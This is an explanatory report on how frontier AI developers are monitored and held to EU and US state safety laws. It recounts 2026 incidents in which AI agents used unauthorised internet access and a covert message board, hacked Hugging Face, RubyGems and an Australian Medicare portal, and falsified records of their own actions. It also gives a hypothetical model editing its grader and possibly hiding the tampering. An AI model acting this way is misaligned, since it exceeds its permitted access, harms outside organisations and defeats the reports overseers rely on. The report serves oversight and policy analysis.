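# Monitoring AI Developers and Enforcing the Rules They Are Under

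## The rules, the developers and the authorities above them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the usual examples. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws on how these companies must handle the worst things their models might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping the developer's control. Monitoring means finding out whether the companies follow these rules, and enforcement means making them comply when they have not. Both are difficult because nearly all the evidence about a model is on the computers of the company that trained it.

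### The company's own rules

The oldest of these rules are the safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Most frameworks set thresholds. The developer names a capability it considers dangerous, such as giving expert-level help with a pathogen, and describes the tests that would detect it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer applies the listed safeguards before deciding whether to release the model or let its own staff use it. Use by staff is called internal deployment, and it can be risky even if customers never get access to the model.

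Frameworks began as voluntary commitments. In May 2024 AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks among the lightest of the nine sets of frontier rules it compares. Statutes later included the same core steps: write a framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. CSIS attributes the resemblance more to the same companies, academics and campaign groups working on all the texts at once than to one government copying another.

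The statutes changed the legal weight of a framework more than its content. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation group METR, explains that California now requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking it is illegal. But the developer still picks the thresholds, and it may change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore weaken an inconvenient rule instead of breaking it, but it has to do so publicly.

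### The laws and their start dates

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, reaches furthest. Its strictest duties for models apply to providers of general-purpose models that took at least 10²⁵ operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip) to train. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can also place smaller models in this tier. Providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. National authorities have no role in enforcing this part of the Act, according to Marcelin's European Parliament briefing, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

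The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the power to enforce them began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market get a further year, until August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a Commission notice republished by the Portuguese trade agency AICEP. An amendment package has since postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the package was still under negotiation.

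The Act states its duties for these models in broad terms. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and which came out on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but Kodama and Chen note that the Act still binds the company, which has to demonstrate compliance by some other adequate means.

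California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American state law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its main duties have applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The 2027 date in some summaries is when the state's first annual reports are due. The law covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the archived copy of the enacted text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). That threshold is ten times the EU's. The heavier duties, including the framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million,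 according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law, in nearly the same words, and covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. While California sends reports to its Office of Emergency Services, New York creates a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, lets that office write further rules, and charges the large developers for its costs.

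Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law's main novelty is requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The statute, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses California's thresholds and takes effect in two steps. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and registration with the state begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and commission an audit begin on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will operate in all three. As of early December 2026, though, only California's law is in force.

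It is hard to establish which companies are above the 10²⁶ threshold. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models above it in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. Kodama and Chen treat Google and Anthropic as covered too. Their longer list is more believable, because Google and Anthropic compete at the same level as the other two, and outside estimates miss whatever a company does not publish. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem, since the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

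### Who can act, and on what knowledge

Five levels of authority bear on a frontier developer.

| Level | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything it records, including training logs, internal tests and staff use of unreleased models | Anything inside the company, up to halting a training run |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Whatever a contract or a statute opens to them | Nothing directly; they test and report |
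| Regulators | In the EU, documents and the model itself on demand; in the states, mainly what developers file | In the EU, corrective measures, fines and withdrawal of a model; in the states, mainly the filings |
| Courts and elected governments | Evidence that the parties bring, and reports that agencies pass up | Penalties, new laws, and orders under existing powers such as export control |
| International bodies | What governments and companies volunteer | Nothing at present |

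The European Commission counts as a regulator here, although it sits above national governments, because it can give companies binding orders. Since August, it has been able to request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require measures that reduce risk, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told a press briefing in September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The American state offices have no comparable powers. When a developer breaks one of the state laws, the main remedy is a civil penalty, which the state's attorney general has to seek in court.

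Knowledge of the model decreases with each step down the table, while legal force increases as far as national governments and then disappears. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, and the executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their models before release. Yet CSIS reports that in the same month the government used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. The government had the power to do this, but it was a blunt power designed for another purpose. There is no such power at the international level, even a blunt one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes interest in Brussels in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, but the deal has yet to be made.

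### Compliance, adequacy and present danger

People arguing about enforcement often conflate three questions: whether the company followed its rules, whether the rules are good enough, and whether the model is dangerous now. Answering "yes" to one doesn't answer the other two.

A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its rules. The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, but the statute does not require an opinion on whether the framework is adequate. A developer that set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model would ever reach it would still pass the audit if it ran every test it promised. To catch the bad threshold, an outsider would have to judge whether the framework would reduce risk enough if the company followed it. None of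 the three state laws requires such an adequacy assessment.

This gap would matter less if the companies' own rules were reliably strict. The 2025 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The index predates all three state laws, so it does not measure their effect, but it is a reason not to assume that a standard is adequate when the company wrote it. The EU is better placed because its Act imposes duties that the company did not write, and the AI Office can examine a model and order changes.

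Danger is also distinct from rule-breaking. A company that files a report late breaks the rules but may endanger nobody. Even a company that follows a sensible framework can find its model doing something that no one thought to test. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how poorly legal categories can match danger. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying European press reports, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

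It is unclear whether those events, which most people would call alarming, are "critical safety incidents" that the state laws oblige a developer to report. The definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If a break-in injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if it involves this kind of deception.

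In Europe, legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents. One likely starting point is the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market.

The remedies differ too. A fine for a broken promise does not stop a model that is causing harm today, and an authority should be able to act against such a model without waiting for proof that somebody broke a promise.

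### What a training log holds and a public report leaves out

Information asymmetry is the gap between what a developer knows about its systems and what an authority can find out. This gap can arise without anyone lying, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a company trains a model by rewarding it for finishing programming tasks, and an automatic checker decides whether each task is done. The company logs scores and samples of the model's work. Halfway through training, the success rate jumps overnight. Engineers read the samples and find that in 6% of them the model edited the checker instead of solving the task. In a few, the model's written reasoning mentions that someone may be looking. The engineers fix the checker and continue training, and by the end the tampering appears in 0.1% of samples. The model may have lost the habit, or it may have learned to hide it. People who have read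 the log can't tell which, but they know there is reason to worry.

SB 53 requires the public report on the same model to summarise the company's risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. The company truthfully writes that it tested for deceptive behaviour and found a low rate, below its threshold. It does not disclose that the rate was once sixty times higher, that engineers stepped in, or whether the final test could distinguish a model that had stopped deceiving from one that had learned to avoid detection. The law bans materially false or misleading statements but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, and this statement might well qualify for the exemption. The company may also redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it explains the redaction as far as it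 can and keeps the full text for five years.

Only access to the underlying records would close the gap. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, the EU code's list of what evaluators may need includes the model's written reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while working), its training data and the results of earlier tests. In the invented case, the earlier test results would reveal the problem.

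The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the summer's incidents to be insufficient, Bot Mutiny reports, and sent both companies requests for information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Office made its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Even with a binding request, the Office has to know what to ask for, and the company has a better idea of which records exist.

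## Checks inside the company

The developer's own staff can notice a dangerous model first, and they are usually the only people who can switch it off the same day. The first level of enforcement is therefore inside the company. Enforcement at this level works only if the people who see a problem can get the work stopped, and if someone is accountable for any decision to continue.

### Who can stop a model

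In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that staff can monitor a system and shut it down. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A company can have a working off switch that nobody is in a position to use. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore ask every developer to say who can stop a training run or a release, rather than only recommend a stop or ask for a delay.

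They accept an answer only if it names a person, gives the date the arrangement took effect, includes a number that someone else can measure (such as how many decisions changed after a challenge), and describes a stop that staff have either used or tested in front of an independent observer. A company may admit that it has never stopped anything, but they call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

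Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. So the group that examines the evidence only advises, and the executives who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. The framework also assigns these roles to bodies rather than named people, which Rosenbacke and colleagues would not accept.

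Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that in cybersecurity, Critical includes a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised that if a model reached this threshold, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

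Probably no one outside the company could enforce that promise. California law requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, but OpenAI wrote a compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework. That document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the promise to halt appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it may be merely voluntary.

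### Decision records and the people who object

As a remedy, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record, made before a decision takes effect. It shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. It also names any decision-maker who overrode a warning. Someone later adds what happened. An independent supervisor reads the whole record, and the public gets a summary that names the owner of the decision but not the people who objected.

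The record has to cover much more than release decisions. By the time an executive approves a release, other people have chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, and any of these choices can matter more than the approval.

Naming an owner for a decision can backfire. People who are too exposed to blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The paper therefore proposes that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, by checking whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. An owner could then pass review after a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not after ignoring a warning without giving a written reason. The paper concedes that this would only reduce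 the problem.

The person who objects needs a different kind of protection. The proposal would keep the objector's name from the public and have the challenge come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. It is modeled on the andon cord at Toyota, which any worker can pull to stop the production line without being punished. Stopping work is harder to justify at an AI company. A worker on a car line can usually point to the faulty part, but a researcher who wants to halt a training run may have only a suspicion and an odd transcript, and the halt may waste days of computing time. The researcher would therefore be under more pressure to let the concern go and would need stronger protection.

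Nobody has tested this scheme at a frontier developer. The case for it rests on governance theory and fifty precedents from other fields. Its four authors acknowledge that the theories do not establish that it would work, and that a company could defeat its purpose, for instance by logging an objection after the decision to make it look as if it had listened. Three of them also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Still, keeping records takes few resources, and a company can start alone without revealing anything about its models' capabilities. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give some idea of what a record might have changed.

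### What OpenAI's staff saw and when they understood it

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Copies of these models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. The agents were mostly not allowed to contact one another, and many were not allowed to use the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for others on 12 May, on an internal software service that the agents came to use as a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and found cases of agents using the internet without permission.

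Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the service that hosted the board. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally wiped the board. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. The leaders in charge of the response did not know that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant, so they fixed a security fault but missed the problem with the models' behaviour, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

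Over the next few days agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. According to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's investigators to agents that had gained administrator access inside OpenAI's own network. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. In Willison's account, OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

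So it took about eight weeks from the first sighting by staff to understand what they had seen, and then one day to go public. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and both it and Anthropic briefed the European Commission before announcing their incidents, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A law requiring faster disclosure would have made little difference here, because for most of that time the people who would have had to report the incident did not know about it.

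The Record noted that OpenAI did not say in its first disclosure what data its agents had reached or how long they had had access. OpenAI gave a few more details in late July, in what Fortune (2026) described as a seven-bullet-point update, published alongside a 23-page report from Hugging Face. OpenAI published its full technical report, which included the missed warnings, on 26 August. The company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

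The decision of 27 June may have been reasonable at the time. On-call engineers see many alerts, and a company that stopped work for each of them would get little done. But a record of the decision would have helped even if the decision had stayed the same, because the leaders who took over on 5 July did not know that colleagues had traced an alert to the message board eight days earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly conclude from the case that developers should measure how long they take to get from a warning sign to an adequate assessment of it.

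Anthropic's detection does not look much better. The company found its own break-ins only by going back through roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. That search turned up three incidents, and later a fourth.

### What outside investigators could confirm

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how an automatic scorer graded them, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of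 their own actions. This may be the most worrying finding for internal checks, because transcripts are the main evidence staff have.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could redact anything non-public, although METR states that the company redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no fee but accepted free model use worth about $400,000. It admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

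OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope, so although outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did in July, the account of what staff knew in May and June comes from the company itself. METR has since argued that outside researchers would need to interview staff to study the causes of such incidents thoroughly, along with other kinds of access that The Decoder lists.

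There is also a dispute about what kind of failure this was. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, published its first brief on the incident in September. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), identifies neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel's more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this moves the blame from the company to the model. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, since the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning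 as proof of intent.

Tucker and colleagues have the stronger case about the weeks between May and July. Staff had seen the behaviour and could have stopped the evaluation, so the delay was a human failure. But Tucker and colleagues' argument doesn't resolve the problem of the falsified transcripts, which will mislead a reviewer who relies on them whether or not the agent that produced them had anything like an intention.

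### The pause in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

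The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If that is roughly right, the safeguards are a continuing expense, which is better evidence of seriousness than a two-week pause.

It is less clear what triggered the pause. OpenAI's announcement cites the Hugging Face incident and, separately, early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, but Fortune reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The trigger matters because the framework required a halt at Critical, not after an incident. In July, safety experts suggested to Fortune that the models behind the attack might already have reached Critical, and the attack does resemble the definition.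 OpenAI reached its conclusion about a different model on 7 August.

The halt was also partial. By 18 August some Astra training and evaluations already met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other Astra workloads remained paused. Whether this satisfied the promise to "halt further development" depends on how one reads OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI was by then rewriting the document that contained the promise, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

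Anthropic also changed its position within weeks. In mid-August, Axios reports, the company maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later it became the second leading developer to reveal that it had temporarily paused some advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. These pauses suggest that a company can tolerate stopping for a couple of weeks, but they are weak evidence of whether it would stop for six months while its competitors continued.

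### The pause in September and the new reviews

The next pause is better evidence that OpenAI's internal checks had improved. In May, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what it meant. In September, the company's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

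One reason may be that OpenAI has changed what staff should do when they are unsure about an alert. Under the procedure it described in August, its most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. Under the new rule, engineers who are unsure are following procedure when they pause a run, so they need less courage to do it.

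OpenAI has also improved its technical control. By November it could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and the output stops if the control system becomes unavailable. Outside testers found gaps in the company's internal monitoring during 2026, and OpenAI then widened the coverage.

The company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards. Holding back a product is a more expensive test of internal checks than delaying an experiment, because the company loses sales as well as time. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as Critical for cybersecurity. The same rating had helped to justify a pause in August. The release is consistent with the framework, which allows development to continue once the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI itself decided that they were.

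OpenAI's models now have to pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, sets out these stages. The company wants the reviews to develop into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Operators in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have to present them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify them at the time.

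A good safety case would help the person who objects, because a specific claim and its evidence are easier to attack than a general feeling among senior colleagues that a model is ready. However, the people who judge the argument still work for the company. At OpenAI, even a disagreement about whether to disclose an incident goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own leaders. When California sued over the Hugging Face incident in November, a spokesman pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and published reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), which are real steps but were all OpenAI's own choice.

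OpenAI also chose when to restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a developer publish in advance the conditions for its next step, such as which tests staff must complete and which incidents they must review. The company could still break its rule, but outsiders would see it do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave binding consequences to a contract that several developers sign, because a strict rule that binds only one company mostly helps its competitors. As far as they can tell, no frontier developer has yet described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

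## How information leaves the company: reports and whistleblowers

An authority cannot act on an incident it does not know about. Once someone inside the company understands what has happened, the information can leave the company in two main ways. The company can file a report required by law, or an employee can disclose the problem.

### The steps of a mandatory report

Under California's SB 53, someone at the company first has to notice that something has gone wrong. The company then decides whether the event is a "critical safety incident", which requires death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, except under the clause on deceptive models. Kodama and Chen explain that the company has 15 days from discovering such an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority,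 such as the police.

The report can be very short. According to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the office may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain it through a records request. The law gives the office no way to check the report against the company's own records.

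Whether an incident gets reported depends mostly on whether the company decides that it qualifies. In California, the Hugging Face attack could count only under the clause on deception. Some of the agents did falsify records of their actions, in an evaluation meant to test hacking rather than deceit. But someone would still have to show that the agents did this to get around OpenAI's monitoring, and that it revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way, and the company's own lawyers consider the question first. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

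California and New York reduce their reliance on developers' own reports by letting members of the public report incidents too, so an outsider who spots an attack doesn't have to wait for the developer to admit it. IRMI, an insurance-education publisher, lists the same four items for a New York report.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
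| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer outside a test for it | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; in the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
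| Who first decides | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
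| What the recipient can do next | Pass the report to other parts of government | Pass the report to other parts of government, including the attorney general | Demand more information, examine the model, require changes, impose fines |

New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth as long as California does, and Illinois will also allow 72 hours. But when the clock starts may matter more than how long it runs. California's starts when the company discovers the incident, while New York's uses a "reasonable belief" standard, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). If the behaviour of OpenAI's agents had qualified as an incident, the company could have argued under California's rule that it discovered the problem only around 19 July, while an official applying New York's rule could have pointed to the security alert of 27 June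 as the start.

The EU code allows twice as long to report a death as to report a stolen model, presumably because a stolen model can go on doing harm while the company writes its report. The first report doesn't have to be complete. According to Kodama and Chen's summary of the code, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it, covering the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That reassurance is useful because a company that expects to be fined for reporting honestly will read the definition of a serious incident as narrowly as it can. Lower penalties for self-reporting would help for the same reason.

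### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

OpenAI seems to have read the European definition narrowly. In May 2026 its agents got into RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share software packages. The registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only in September, after independent security researchers had published their findings. It says the agents used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

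In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems. The company also had not reported that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board. It had reported the Hugging Face attack, the most serious of its known incidents.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke the law. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the Act required the missing RubyGems report, but Euractiv points out that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. The statutory definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.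 Many of these terms are themselves undefined. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

Lawyers disagree about whether even the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers, is reportable. Fischer and Presta think the statutory definition arguably leaves it out. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the definition covers it but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. If lawyers can disagree about this attack, the definition is too narrow or too vague to rely on.

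### The Medicare portal

Late reporting mostly hurts whoever runs the system an agent has entered. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government heard about it in September. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. By that account, the company did not notice the breach until about August. A strict reporting deadline would have cut one month from the three-month delay, and only better monitoring could have prevented the rest.

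Throughout that time, the people responsible for the portal had no warning of an intruder, so they couldn't check what the agent had reached or preserve logs, which systems often delete after a few weeks. The damage seems to have been small. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor, though he also called the incident "completely unacceptable". But in June nobody in the government could judge whether the damage was minor. The delay also hurt OpenAI, because by November the government was planning tighter rules.

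OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Companies often delay reporting for this reason, but a well-designed rule can remove the need to wait. The EU code lets companies report in stages, and New York lets a company amend its first report when it learns more, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

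These laws might still have done little for Australia. Nobody was hurt, so the state definitions probably would not have applied. The mandatory reports also go to the developer's regulators, not to the organisation the agent attacked, and California's list of bodies that may receive a copy includes no foreign government. Google was also slow to disclose an incident. Fischer and Presta write that it waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

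### Summaries of internal use and three gaps

Incident reports don't show how developers use their models when nothing has visibly failed, so California and New York also require large developers to submit confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, but California lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule if it notifies the state in writing.

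Internal use deserves separate attention because staff may use a more dangerous version of a model than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let a model change experimental code or launch training runs. If the model helps design its successor, decisions about its use affect every later product, and nobody outside the company sees those decisions.

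The quarterly summaries show only part of this. They do not include the test data, so the state has to trust the company's description. They also can't include anything the company itself hasn't understood. OpenAI's summary for April to June 2026, for instance, could easily have left out the agents' message board.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how the EU Act, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill treat internal deployment. One is that the scope of the rules is ambiguous. The state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A model could start as one team's experiment and become something the whole company relies on, with no clear point at which the duty to review began.

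The rules also leave a gap because they rely on assessments at fixed points, while an internal model can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more than it could when it was assessed. Yet if each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company has no duty to disclose anything before the next quarterly summary. The EU code goes further by requiring a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the company still decides which changes are material.

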